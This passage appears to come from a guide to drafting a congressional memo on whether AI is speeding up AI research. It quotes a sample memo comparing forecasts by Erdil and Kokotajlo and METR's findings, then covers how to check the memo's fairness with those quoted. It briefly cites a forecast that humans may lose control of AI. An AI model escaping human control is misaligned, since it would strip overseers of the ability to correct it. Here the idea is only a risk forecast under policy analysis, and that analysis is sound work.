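> The main open question is whether better AI, without more computing power, will keep making research faster. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of a runaway loop within three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. A repeat of METR's study in late 2027 would help, because a figure well above 2 would support Kokotajlo and one near 2 would support Erdil. But progress is getting harder to measure, so the answer may be unclear.
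>
> Neither estimate is the chance of mass deaths. METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially.
>
> If Kokotajlo is right, Congress may have about a year, and it needs the companies' evidence now. If Erdil is right, there is more time, and the evidence would show whether that changes. If extra computing explains much of the speed-up, as the researcher Karthik Tadepalli argues, developers should report that too. Requiring disclosure is useful in all three cases, but a leak could help rivals. A pause is a separate decision, and Erdil thinks it is too early for one.

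The memo fits on one page in small type. It is ordered so that a member who stops after the second paragraph will have read the finding, its limits and the name of the group that measured it. Cotra's arithmetic and dprkay's graph go in an annex because neither would change the vote.

The date for settling the open question is the weakest part of the memo. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to saturated. If no one can measure the pace in late 2027, the member shouldn't take the lack of data as good news. A steady pace wouldn't settle the cause either, because nostalgebraist would expect it, while Cotra argues that AI has to help more and more just to hold the pace at twice the old rate. A second jump at OpenAI,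 which already had its gain from the new training method, would count against nostalgebraist's explanation.

The bill would not need METR to publish anything. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would get one company's evidence faster, but it wouldn't show whether the other companies are speeding up too.

### Would both sides accept it?

The last check is to send each person the sentences about them and ask what they would change. Kokotajlo's exchange with Patel shows why. Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't think we will probably all be dead in a couple of years, and that he predicts a loss of control unless the companies slow down substantially. An aide who relied on the introduction would have missed that condition, which matters most to a lawmaker because a law could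 slow the companies down.

Erdil could fairly object to a memo that called him unconcerned. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the situation calls for a serious plan in either case, and a 10% to 20% chance of a runaway loop is hardly reassuring. Cotra could object to "Cotra predicts superintelligence within a year," because that is the result of a simple extrapolation that assumes the gains compound. Tadepalli wrote that computing explains "much" of the speed-up, so "most" would be wrong. METR's staff might want the memo to mention that their conclusions relied more on evidence they couldn't publish than on evidence they could.

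The aide should accept a person's corrections about what they think and why, but turn down requests to soften the other side's case or to remove mention of a stake the person would rather not see in print.
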